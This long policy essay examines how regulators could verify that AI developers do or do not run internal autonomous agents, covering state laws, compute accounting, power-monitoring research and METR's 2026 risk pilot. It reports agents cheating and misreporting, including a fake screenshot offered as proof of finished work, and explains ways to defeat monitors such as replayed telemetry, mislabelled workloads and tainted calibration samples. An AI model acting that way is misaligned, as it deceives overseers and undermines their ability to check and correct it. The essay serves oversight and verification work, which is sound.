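New York's register solves part of this problem by requiring developers to identify themselves. Today's largest companies were already easy to identify. Regulators would know without a register that OpenAI trains large models and earns more than $500 million a year. Individual systems are harder to identify, so a regulator that knows the company may still not know which systems to ask about. A badly drafted tool-only rule would have the same flaw. If an overseer could demand activity logs only from companies that run agents, it would need those logs to establish that a company runs agents.

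Lawmakers could avoid this by basing jurisdiction on facts that outsiders can see, such as revenue or chip purchases, and then letting the overseer ask about everything inside the company. Nuclear safeguards agreements work roughly this way. SB 53 takes a small step in this direction by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after, any updates to the definitions of who is covered, considering whether people outside the company can verify them.

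### A developer reports that it has no agents

Suppose Congress has passed the federal bill, and a developer with offices in San Francisco, New York and Dublin has a powerful model that it has never released. In January 2027, the developer falsely tells each regulator that it uses no autonomous agents internally.

If a developer told California's Office of Emergency Services that it ran no autonomous agents internally, the office could file the statement with the developer's quarterly summary and write back with questions, but SB 53 would not oblige the developer to answer. Only the Attorney General could sue, and would first need some evidence. The law bans false statements about catastrophic risk, its management and the developer's compliance with its own framework, so it might not cover a statement that only says the developer runs no agents. The ban would probably apply if the developer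 had written that it faced no catastrophic risk from agents because it ran none. The law also exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, which might protect executives who had checked but missed an agent that one engineer ran overnight. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

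New York's office could pass the statement to the attorney general, and might be able to write rules requiring more detail in future summaries. Fines could reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. But the office would have no more evidence than California's office that anything was wrong.

The European Commission could ask for documents about the agents in Dublin. The developer might reply that the Act did not apply because it had never placed the model on the market, and the resulting dispute over Recital 97 could delay access to any logs for a long time. This defence would fail if the agents had used a model that the developer also sold in Europe. Even then, documents and logs would be more useful than an evaluation of the model only if the developer had kept them and handed them over.

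The Department of Energy could request the model's weights, but code would be more useful because it should include the short program that runs the agent. To find that program, the department would need to know where to look in the company's millions of lines of code, or request all of them. The developer could also have deleted the program.

In each case, the regulator would probably have to wait for a leak, an incident or a report from an employee. SB 53 protects some employees who report violations, but mainly those who work on safety risks.

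### Proposals to add verification

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual third-party audits, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. In September 2026 he signed two laws about auditors. Neither makes audits compulsory, as *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains, although the title of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (2026) gives that impression. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved verification organisations, and a developer that uses one may be able to cite the audit in its defence if someone later sues. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to join a state register from 2029.

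Newsom went further later that month in *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), asking officials whether the state should require large developers to host verification organisations in their labs for periodic audits. He also asked about independent checks of the risk assessments that developers file and a broader definition of reportable incidents.

On November 18, the officials recommended mandatory independent testing and verification through every stage of "training, development, and deployment", according to a release from the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They also want developers to be open about how far they have automated AI research, and the state to have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, a term the release uses only for cases without human input.

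These recommendations would help a verifier, but the eventual law could leave a gap if it kept SB 53's definition of "deploy". A finished model that employees used every day would not count as deployed, and the developer could deny that it was still in development. Lawmakers could close this gap by explicitly covering internal use. The cap would also not apply to most internal agents, such as one that handles contracts, because they aren't designing a successor. A developer could also avoid the cap by keeping a person nominally involved in the research.

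Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Moses points out that California laws usually take effect the January after they pass. A law passed in 2027 would normally apply from 2028, unless two thirds of the legislature voted to bring it in sooner.

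The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published its own advice, *Trust but Verify* (2026), eight days before the recommendations came out. In it, Singer, Bateman and colleagues say SB 53 trusts companies to design their own safety practices while empowering government to verify their claims. This describes the law's aim better than its text, which lets the state receive claims but not inspect anything. They in effect concede this by urging California to strengthen outside evaluation and assessment, make sure government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for the full automation of AI research. They also advise regulators to decide early how detailed the safety frameworks should be, because choices made now will shape the system for years. One of the writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the summaries developers must send, and another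 has joined Anthropic, one of those developers.

Kwon and Casper offer more specific options. Developers could submit the evaluation data behind their summaries, keep auditable records of changes to internal systems, and let regulators inspect them periodically. Laws could make executives personally liable for knowingly misdescribing internal systems. The auditable records would be the most useful for checking a developer's claim that it runs no agents internally, provided they recorded what the systems did as well as how they changed.

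A serious objection to forced disclosure is that it could expose a developer's trade secrets to competitors through leaks, security breaches or public-records laws. Agent logs would be especially sensitive, because they could show every experiment the agents ran, including the failures. Kwon and Casper reply that other industries have managed similar conflicts. The US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, and drug companies give regulators detailed trial plans before testing begins. Confidential inspection seems workable for AI too, but it would require secure facilities and staff who could understand the material.

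Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* describes the pool of qualified evaluators as thin, while researchers at RAND propose a task force to set European evaluation standards. A state that made audits compulsory in 2027 might find few people able to carry them out.

Cost and flexibility are the other common objections. Industry groups including TechNet opposed SB 53 unless the legislature amended it, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which also covers a similar new law in Illinois, argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules. This is a reasonable argument against fixed technical standards, but a much weaker one against checking whether a company's own statements are true, since the checks could change along with the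 technology. The cost also matters less for companies with over $500 million in revenue than for the smaller developers that California's proposed baseline standards would cover.

Kwon and Casper also raise the possibility of setting a limit on a physical quantity, such as the total computing power a developer uses to run a system. A company would find it harder to dispute such a number than the word "extensively". The number might match the real risk poorly, but a regulator could at least try to measure it.

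## Accounting for a developer's computing power

AI companies run agents on specialised chips that are bulky, expensive and possible to count. An overseer could calculate how much work a developer's chips could have done, subtract the work the developer declared, and ask the developer to explain the rest. This method, called compute accounting, resembles the material balance in nuclear safeguards, but it tracks hours of chip time instead of kilograms of plutonium.

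Two reports describe how this accounting might work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, sets out six layers of verification, three of them technical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates how soon dozens of mechanisms could be ready.

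Both reports are about treaties between states, and about very large projects. Baker and colleagues cover work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. Scher and Thiergart's main example is a ban on large training runs. Training means adjusting a model's weights, and inference means running the finished model. Tools and agents both use inference, so a method that detects training would not necessarily help enforce a tool-only rule.

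### Looking for clusters that nobody declared

A developer might misuse a cluster (a group of chips that work together) that the overseer knows about, or run a hidden one. Baker and colleagues treat these as separate problems. A developer that wanted to cheat would choose whichever was less likely to be detected, so close monitoring of known clusters would achieve little if hidden ones were easy to build. Because a developer could also do a little of each, the overseer could set the threshold for each problem at half the overall limit.

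Scher and Thiergart would find unknown clusters by tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, whereas the world has tens of thousands of data centres, and satellite images are unlikely to show which ones hold AI chips. Every owner would register its chips and their location, and update the registry after selling or moving any. Inspectors would visit to count the chips and check the identity of a random sample. Between visits, cameras and guarded exits would show whether anyone had carried chips out.

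New chips could be added to the registry at the factory. Older chips are harder to register because companies bought millions of them before anyone kept track. Baker and colleagues cite estimates that Nvidia shipped half a million of its H100 chips in 2023 and between 1.5 and 2 million in 2024.

A chip could also help prove its location. Servers around the world would send it messages, and since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply would show that the chip was near the server that sent the message. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key stored inside it. Anyone who extracted the key could use another machine to reply in its place, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect their keys well enough.

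These methods work best for big clusters. Baker and colleagues suggest that owners of a few chips could be exempt. Scher and Thiergart worry that developers could spread one training run across many sites, and think that even data centres with a few hundred chips might need monitoring. For internal agents, exempting a few hundred chips would probably be much too generous, because each chip might run many agents at once.

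### Checking what known chips are doing

The most direct evidence would come from the chips. Many have secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. Baker and colleagues propose using it to load software that signs a certificate for each job, recording which model ran on which data. The chip would also count its certificates, so that the developer couldn't delete one without detection. Existing chips are probably not secure enough for this. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component. Replacing four million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion.

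An overseer could attach its own devices to the developer's chips instead of relying on the chips themselves. A network tap would copy a sample of the data passing between chips or servers, and the overseer would compare it with what the declared work should produce. The tap could not store everything, because that would fill a one-terabyte drive within about ten seconds. Nobody has yet worked out how to confirm from such data that a cluster ran only the declared program. Taps might be more useful for finding agents than for finding training, because an agent's instructions and commands travel in and out of the server as text. Encryption would hide that text unless the developer shared the key.

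Sensors that measure electrical power are simpler, and engineers could fit them to existing chips, but they give only a rough idea of how much work a chip did. Scher and Thiergart see more promise in a small secure computer, sealed with the AI chip in a tamper-proof box. Opening the box would destroy the chip. The computer could record what was in the chip's memory, or stop the chip from working when a licence expired.

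Inspectors could also go to the site and read the code. This needs no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart point out that access can often make up for immature technology. But it would expose some of the developer's most valuable secrets to outsiders.

The overseer could check whether declared work happened by running some of it again. The developer would log every request, with the input, the model and the output. The overseer would pick entries at random and repeat them on a cluster that both sides trusted. If 3% of the entries were false, a sample of 100 would include at least one about 95% of the time (1 − 0.97^100). Even an honest developer's outputs might not match the repeated ones exactly, because the result can depend on random numbers, rounding and which requests the chips processed together. Baker and colleagues think developers could record or control all of these, and estimate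 that storing the data would add about 0.01% to the cost of inference.

Scher and Thiergart published these estimates in November 2024:

| Mechanism | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chip owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors counting chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Monitored exits from data centres | High | Under 2 years |
| Chips that confirm their location | High | 2–4 years |
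| Recognising approved work from power use and similar readings | High | Under 2 years |
| Compute accounting | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Re-running a sample of work | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Sealed monitoring computers | Medium | 2–5 years |

The shorter of the estimated periods have passed as of December 2026, but the estimates assumed strong political support, which has not appeared. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the technology. They expect developers to be able to get around both the chip features and the attached devices until research advances substantially, and they suggest relying at first on interviews and whistleblowers.

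The task may be easier for a national regulator than for a treaty body. Both reports assume that a government might help the developer cheat and might even control the chipmaker. An American regulator checking an American company could probably trust Nvidia. Baker and colleagues note that an overseer who trusted the chips' built-in counters wouldn't need separate sensors to estimate how much work the chips had done.

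### How much work could go unexplained

The accounting itself is a subtraction, with every quantity in chip-hours:

```
unexplained compute = capacity − idle time − declared work
```

For example, a developer with 100,000 chips has a capacity of 100,000 chip-hours in one hour. If 15,000 of these are idle and declared work accounts for another 84,000, then 1,000 chip-hours are unexplained.

Whether the unexplained chip time matters depends on the measurement error. Suppose the standard error is 0.6% of capacity for the overseer's figure for active chip time and 0.8% for its figure for the declared work. If the errors are independent, the combined standard error is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1%, or 1,000 chip-hours. The unexplained amount is no larger than a typical error, so the overseer would ignore it.

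An alarm set at three standard errors, as in the plutonium example, would sound only when the gap exceeded 3,000 chip-hours, so the detection threshold is a little over 3,000 chips. The chance of an alarm would reach 95% only if the developer were using about 4,600 chips.

Models read and write text in fragments called tokens. If each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second and each agent uses 50 a second, one chip can run 20 agents at once, and 3,000 chips can run 60,000.

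Some published figures lead to very different estimates of how many tokens a chip can process. Baker and colleagues consider a model with 70 billion weights running on an H100 chip. The model needs about 140 billion operations per token, and the chip can perform at most 1.98 quadrillion operations a second, so it can process at most about 14,000 tokens a second. Real chips process fewer, and Baker and colleagues estimate that developers achieve anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of a chip's theoretical speed, depending on the work.

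Cost provides another check on how many chips an agent needs. The nine research agents in Anthropic's April demonstration cost $22.50 per agent-hour, which would rent about 11 chips per agent at the $2 per chip-hour that Baker and colleagues assume. Running an agent probably takes fewer chips than that, because the bill may include a profit margin and the cost of the agents' own experiments.

| Assumption | Agents per chip | Agents on 3,000 chips |
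|---|---|---|
| Illustration: 1,000 tokens a second per chip | 20 | 60,000 |
| H100 at its theoretical ceiling | 283 | about 850,000 |
| H100 at 1% of its ceiling | 2.8 | about 8,500 |
| Cost of Anthropic's demonstration | 0.09 | about 270 |

The first three rows use the assumed rate of 50 tokens a second per agent. Real agents spend some time waiting for commands to finish, which would let a chip serve more of them, but they also have to reread long records of their own work, which would use more computing power.

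The highest estimate is about 3,000 times the lowest, so no single estimate deserves much weight. But even 270 agents running continuously would work about 194,000 hours in a 30-day month, roughly as many as 1,200 full-time employees. Baker and colleagues accept that small deployments could go undetected because they fall within the sensors' margin of error. This method therefore could not reliably verify compliance with a rule that forbade even one agent.

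### Why a 1% error is optimistic

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do the accounting, each with its own source of error. The simplest is to assume that the developer ran its declared work efficiently. The overseer calculates how many operations the work required and divides by the number that a well-run chip performs in an hour. If the declared work took 10^24 operations and the overseer assumes that an H100 can reach 50% of its theoretical speed, the work should have taken about 281,000 chip-hours. If the developer reached 55%, it would have needed only about 255,000, leaving about 9% of that time free for undeclared work.

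The overseer could assume a higher speed to prevent this, but then honest developers with less efficient software could not account for all their chip time. Baker and colleagues suggest giving these developers technical help to reach the assumed speed.

Another option is to estimate the number of operations from the chips' power draw, but this is also difficult because power use depends on the type of calculation, the temperature and how often the chip fetches data from memory. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day, which is already more than the error assumed above.

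During training, chips also often repeat calculations to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run that needs 10^25 operations while the chips perform 1.5 × 10^25. A developer that falsely claimed to have repeated these calculations could use a third of the claimed operations for other work. Inference doesn't normally involve such repetition, so its accounts should leave less room for this kind of false claim.

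Watching for longer would reduce some of the error. If the 1% error were random and independent from day to day, averaging over 30 days would cut it to about 0.18% and the threshold to roughly 550 chips. Averaging would not remove the error from a wrong assumption about efficiency, which would be similar every day. If such mistakes raised the overall standard error to 5%, the threshold would be 15,000 chips, or 300,000 agents at the illustrative rate.

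The remaining method is to compare each chip's power use with the pattern its declared work should produce. This avoids some of the assumptions about efficiency. Researchers tested the method in 2026.

### What the tests of 2026 detected

Training produces a recognisable pattern because it repeats a cycle of processing data, then updating the model's weights. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second samples covering 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Disguising training as inference slowed the training by 28% to 69%.

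Built-in counters can do about as well when the operator is honest. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari used readings that chips already report and reached about 98% accuracy, although detection fell to 43% for the best-disguised training. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that the operator's own software collects these readings, so a dishonest operator could replay old ones. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores timing and memory tests that would not rely on the chip's counters, for cases where the overseer trusts neither the chip nor the computer that controls it.

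A meter on the power supply of a whole data centre would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated one that detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs. They have not yet tried it on a real facility.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports the closest test to compute accounting. Kimpson recorded the supply current of an H200 while it was idle or doing permitted inference, and built a monitor that raised an alarm at anything else. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training he hid among the inference, typically within three seconds. It also gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour.

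The monitor had learned from recordings of declared work, so an operator could easily defeat it by secretly running training while the inspectors were recording. Adding 18 short samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm level stopped the monitor from detecting one of the hidden runs at all.

None of these systems is likely to find an agent, because they detect training, and an agent can run for weeks without training anything. Kimpson's monitor would probably treat an agent's inference as permitted work. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting how much data can pass between groups of about 128 chips, but this limit is meant to block large training runs while allowing text inference, so it would allow agents too.

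### Work declared under the wrong name

Even if the overseer measured everything perfectly and found no unexplained compute, the developer might have run agents and declared them as something else. It could label them as evaluations, since testing an agent means letting it act, or as synthetic data generation, in which a model produces training data for other models. It could also label them as serving customers, because customers' requests run on the same models.

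Power readings would not expose the false label. Kimpson and colleagues explain that inference systems process requests in batches, adding and removing requests at every step. A chip might therefore generate a customer's answer and an internal agent's next command at the same time.

Logs would be much more informative. An agent's program sends the whole record back at each step, so an overseer could see which requests form a chain, how long the chain lasted and how quickly the steps followed one another. Nobody could have reviewed 40 commands that ran within 20 seconds. If there were five minutes between commands, a person might have approved each one, or the commands might have been slow to run. The overseer would then need a record of the approvals, which would come from the developer's own software.

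No team of inspectors could read millions of these chains. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might do it, with the advantage that the overseer could afterwards wipe the auditors' memory of the developer's secrets. They say it is unclear when such systems will be reliable enough. The auditors they describe would be agents, so a tool-only rule would need an exception for them.

Re-running logged requests could show that the logs were genuine. A developer might try to cover an agent's computing time with invented requests, but the logged outputs would have to match those the overseer got by repeating the requests. Producing matching outputs would normally take as much computing as the agent had used, unless the developer found a way to predict them with less. Baker and colleagues propose some defences against such prediction, such as checking the model's intermediate calculations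 as well as its final answer. But a genuine agent run that the developer labelled "evaluation" would pass, because re-running confirms only the model's output, not the developer's purpose.

To check what the chips were used for, the overseer would have to trace their output. An evaluation should produce a score, synthetic data should appear in a training set, and work done for customers should go to actual customers. Baker and colleagues suggest that large customers could keep their own logs and that an overseer could check the identities of a sample of small ones. These measures would help to reveal a "customer" that was really one of the developer's own teams. The overseer could also check whether the quantities were plausible. If a developer used 10,000 chips for evaluations all year and could produce only a few dozen scores, the overseer would have good reason to investigate.

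This would not settle cases in which one run had two purposes, such as a test in which an agent fixes a real bug. A developer could also train a model on the record of an agent's work and still put the agent's code into its products. The overseer could compare the code from declared tests with the code in the developer's products, but might miss code that an engineer had since rewritten.

Charnock and colleagues avoid part of the problem because their list of privileged tasks includes evaluations and generating training data. Under their proposed disclosures, a developer would gain nothing by moving work between these labels. They also want developers to report what share of their internal inference uses internally deployed models, measured in operations, chip-hours or tokens and averaged over the month before publication. An overseer could compare this share with its own accounts, but the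 developer would know which month counted and could move some of the work to another month.

Scher and Thiergart think the most promising way to monitor inference is to keep a model's weights in a few highly secure data centres and closely watch everything that runs there. If no copy could leave, the overseer could log every request to the model. This seems the best technical fit for a tool-only rule, because it doesn't depend on the number of chips involved. They say it would take significant investment to build security that could stop the developer's own staff from removing the weights. They also mention a more speculative version, in which one small part of the model runs only at a monitored site and the rest can run anywhere.

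### Rented chips and other companies' agents

Developers also rent chips from cloud companies, so counting only the chips they own would miss some. Baker and colleagues would therefore require declarations from organisations that use large clusters as well as from those that own them. Cloud companies usually charge by the chip-hour, so an overseer could compare their bills with the developer's declaration. Rented chips may be easier to check in this way than owned ones, because a second company keeps records of them. The comparison would be less useful if the cloud company and the developer were part of the same business, as they are at Google.

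Small rentals would still be easy to miss. At the rates in Anthropic's demonstration, ten agents running continuously for 30 days would cost only $162,000 and use far fewer than the thousands of chips at which Baker and colleagues' declarations would begin.

Compute accounting cannot detect a developer's staff using another company's agents over the internet. The developer's own chips do none of the inference, so its accounts can still balance. The company selling the service would truthfully declare the work as inference for customers. It might be selling only access to a model, because the developer's staff could write the short program that keeps the agent going and run it on a laptop.

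The overseer would then need the provider's records, which would show which accounts belonged to the developer, how many requests each one sent and whether the requests formed long chains. But they would not identify employees who used personal accounts, and a provider in another country might refuse to hand them over. The overseer could also look for payments to AI companies, although Baker and colleagues treat financial audits only as a supplement because people can forge documents. Or the overseer could make the developer send all its traffic with outside AI services through a single logged connection, which would cover computers on the company's network but not an engineer's laptop at home.

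Baker and colleagues suggest that if a cloud provider fails to report a violation it could reasonably have noticed, an overseer might take this as a sign of complicity. This would give providers a reason to look for violations. It would work better for large training runs than for agents, because a provider that sees a long chain of requests usually can't tell whether someone at the developer approved each step.

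## METR's assessment of internal agents at four companies

If an overseer can't tell from a developer's chips whether the developer is running agents, it can ask the developer. In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, asked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI about their internal use of AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers February 16 to March 16.

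In the pilot, METR assumed that the companies ran internal agents and wanted to know whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". Under a tool-only rule, a rogue deployment would be undeclared use that even the developer didn't know about.

### How the companies' answers became a public report

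In late 2025, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) had proposed assessing each company as a whole at regular intervals, using information requested from the companies, and combining the results into a public overview of the industry. Outside evaluators had mostly looked at a single model around the time of its release. Regular company-wide assessments suit internal deployment much better, because internal systems have no release date.

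Each company let METR use its most capable internal model or models and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Each also filled in a questionnaire about what the models could do, how staff used AI, how the company monitored it and how fast progress was.

In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who ran the process at METR, describes its drawbacks. She writes that METR had to plan its argument about risk before it saw any answers, and every question needed an obvious link to the danger of AI systems acting against their developers' wishes. METR could ask about specific worries but could not make open-ended requests such as "describe your training process in detail". She says this left no room to discover problems that nobody had thought of. METR's contacts at each company passed the answers up to their superiors, and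 lawyers and communications staff reviewed them before METR received what Cotra calls a "Very Official Response".

METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report within those limits. For months, only a small group inside METR could see and discuss all the evidence. Cotra writes that new considerations came up as soon as the group could talk to other researchers.

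The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small changes in response to their comments. But the companies had no right to approve the report, whereas earlier agreements had required METR to submit some of its evaluations for approval.

### Means, motive and opportunity

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), this meant the agents couldn't have hidden a large rogue deployment from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

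When METR assessed the agents' means, it found that they could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. In one benchmark, for example, agents had to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. The agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

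The evidence about the agents' motives came largely from cases of cheating. The report documents 44 incidents in which agents overreached, deceived people or both, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article that calls for compulsory assessments. On the hardest tasks, 16% of successful runs involved cheating. One agent presented a fake screenshot of a web app as proof that it had finished a job. Another accidentally saw the correct answer to a question and widened its margin of error to make its own answer look less suspicious. These agents were trying to complete a task or appear to have done so. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

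On opportunity, METR found that the most advanced models still needed to reason in ordinary language to solve hard problems, so a company that monitored this reasoning would probably notice a harmful plan. The companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of bad behaviour, but their quality varied, and a deliberate attempt to get around them could succeed.

METR's conclusion about large rogue deployments rests on the assumption that the company is trying to find the agents. A developer deliberately breaking a tool-only rule would be helping to hide them, and the result provides very little evidence about whether an outsider could find them in that case.

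### What METR tested and what the companies told it

METR combined its own experiments with information from the companies. The mix differed a lot from one question to the next:

| Question | METR's own tests | Information from the companies |
|---|---|---|
| What can the agents do? | Four of METR's benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks | How staff use agents |
| Would they attempt something harmful? | Cheating during METR's tests | Incidents reported privately, training incentives, the companies' own experiments |
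| Would safeguards stop them? | Models' performance without written reasoning, experiments on misleading reasoning, three weeks of tests inside Anthropic | Model designs, monitoring arrangements, statements about training |
| How many agents run, and where? | None listed | General descriptions of internal use |

METR also used public information, such as the documents that companies publish with new models.

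A tool-only rule would depend mainly on the last row, where the evidence was thinnest. Secure AI Now quotes three of the answers about internal use. Anthropic said that AI wrote "a large percentage" of its code. Google said that staff used AI assistance in "almost all work that involves writing code". OpenAI described AI assistance as "embedded in day-to-day R&D workflows". None of these answers gives the number of agents, identifies the teams that run them or distinguishes agents from tools, so an overseer could not tell from them whether a company was breaking a tool-only rule.

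METR didn't need to count agents to judge whether one could start a rogue deployment. The agents' capabilities, system access and monitoring mattered more. Secure AI Now reports that agents often had permissions similar to those of human employees, and that METR knew of no company with strict requirements for human oversight of their actions. These findings are useful for a risk assessment even if nobody knows whether the company runs 5,000 agents or 50,000. Under a tool-only rule, whether a company runs any agents at all could matter more than how many it runs.

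The count of 44 incidents depends partly on what companies chose to report. Some incidents came from METR's own tests and public documents, but others came from private reports. A company that kept poor records or said nothing would contribute fewer incidents and might look safer than one that told METR everything.

The pilot included one claim of absence. Cotra says that all four companies, when asked by METR, said they did not use a model design capable of long reasoning in "neuralese", an internal form that people can't read. METR had some independent evidence on this, because it could test how well models performed on four benchmarks without writing out their reasoning. A model capable of long hidden reasoning should still have done well on hard problems under those conditions.

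METR could run this test for neuralese because the claim was about the model itself. No such test exists for a claim about agents, because the same model can be used as a tool or an agent. Even for neuralese, METR could test only the models it received, and it relied on each company to say that these were its most capable.

Questionnaire answers are most useful when an assessor can compare them with other evidence. In late March, METR published the results of three weeks of tests inside Anthropic by an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to some of its internal systems and staff. This METR researcher could try Anthropic's monitoring software directly instead of relying on a description of it. But an Anthropic employee had started that collaboration separately from the pilot, and METR did nothing equivalent at the other three companies during the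 pilot. The researcher also tested only some of the monitoring and security systems and did not look for every agent in the company, which would have been a different and much larger job.

Descriptions can mislead even a well-informed reader who suspects no dishonesty. Cotra writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had read OpenAI's initial post but still had a "fundamentally incorrect conception" of the July 2026 break-in until she helped to investigate it.

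### How the pilot's limits would affect a claim of absence

METR writes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability", because any company could leave for any reason until it had approved the use of its non-public information. If one had left, the public would never have known that it had taken part. METR offered this option to help maintain good relations with the companies.

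Suppose ten companies join a similar exercise under a tool-only rule. Three of them discover agents they had failed to declare, and leave. The published report then covers the other seven, all of which say they have no agents. Even if those seven answers are true, the report would badly misrepresent the industry because it would omit the three companies that had undeclared agents. An overseer would need to publish the list of participants at the start or treat a withdrawal as a warning sign.

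Redactions would cause a different problem, because METR let the companies remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. It noted this only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR calls that decision "a subjective judgment call" and says that companies removed several interesting details without a note in the report.

This standard is defensible for a risk assessment. If a company redacted the fact that one team left four agents running overnight, METR's view of rogue deployments would probably stay the same, because everyone already knew that the company ran agents. But the same fact would disprove a claim that the company ran none. An assessor checking such a claim would therefore have to disclose every redaction about internal use, however small, and would probably need the right to publish any counterexample.

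METR also held back some of its own criticism. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the core assessment. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and avoided inviting obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. METR's relationship with the companies matters because they can refuse it access and because it relies on them for some of the computing it uses in its research.

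Early evidence of undeclared agents would probably be weak and unflattering to the company. An assessor might notice that a small team had produced a surprising amount of code, or that two answers weren't quite consistent. Neither would prove anything, so an assessor following METR's practice might leave both out. Readers then couldn't tell a company that had raised no suspicions from one that had raised several. Comparing companies would also help. If three companies said they depended on agents for most of their engineering and the fourth kept pace while claiming to use none, an overseer should ask how.

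METR stands by its conclusions despite these limits. It needed only some good examples to support its finding that agents plausibly could start a rogue deployment, and it had them, so a few missing details would be unlikely to overturn the finding. The limits would seem much more damaging to a claim of absence, which a single missing detail could disprove.

Secure AI Now wants Congress to make assessments like METR's compulsory. Companies could then no longer withdraw quietly, and the assessor would depend less on their goodwill. A law could also set a stricter standard for redactions. But the assessment would still rely on companies' own answers to a questionnaire.

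### If a company had answered that it ran no agents

Suppose one of the four companies had told METR in February 2026 that it ran no internal agents. Tests of the company's model could have shown only that the model worked well as an agent, which the company could readily admit without contradicting its claim. Signs that the company had trained the model for long autonomous tasks wouldn't have proved much either, because developers also sell models to customers for such tasks.

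METR might have caught a careless lie if the company had reported an incident involving an agent doing real work, or described software for monitoring agents it claimed not to have. Public statements by its staff might also have contradicted its answer. But the company's lawyers would have read the whole questionnaire before METR did, and would probably have removed any contradiction they noticed.

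The company's answer might also have been true only under its own definition of an agent, perhaps one as narrow as Google DeepMind's definition of a fully autonomous code change. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra says that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to "verify" or "disprove". An overseer would do better to ask whether, in the past 90 days, any model had carried out more than ten commands in a row without a person approving each one. That question would be harder to evade, but METR would still have had no way to check the answer.

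A company's statement that it runs no agents would be weak evidence on its own, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an overseer thinks a company is equally likely to run agents or not. Every company without agents says it has none, and so do nine out of ten companies with agents. After hearing "none", the overseer should be only 53% confident that it is true (1 / 1.9). If the overseer then makes a search that would expose 60% of the liars and finds nothing, its confidence should rise to 74% (1 / (1 + 0.9 × 0.4)). As long as most companies with agents would lie, nearly all the assurance has to come from the search.

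The companies' frankness in the pilot, when running agents was legal, is weak evidence of how they would answer under a ban.

At most, METR could have reported that the company denied running agents, that its model was capable of acting as one, and that nothing METR had seen contradicted the denial. This is much weaker than the IAEA's finding of "no indications" of undeclared nuclear activity, which inspectors make only after an extensive search. METR did count what it called "noteworthy absences of evidence" when it judged what agents could do and whether they would attempt harm. Such absences are informative when many people would have noticed and reported a striking event, but an agent fixing bugs overnight would not attract that attention.

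Cotra prefers a far more radical remedy, the AI Futures Project's Plan A proposal, under which outsiders could see almost anything that an AI company's own researchers can see. She writes that checking compliance would then be "almost trivial", partly because researchers at rival companies could spot violations. She concedes that this openness would eliminate extremely valuable trade secrets, and expects the world to settle for a more limited system of outside audits. Even with full access to research, outsiders might miss agents in the sales or legal departments unless they could also see ordinary business records.

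### What METR has done since

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Its list of publications, *Updates*, showed no second multi-company report in late November, and its home page showed none as of December 5. Both pages also omit the first report, so a second could conceivably exist without appearing on either.

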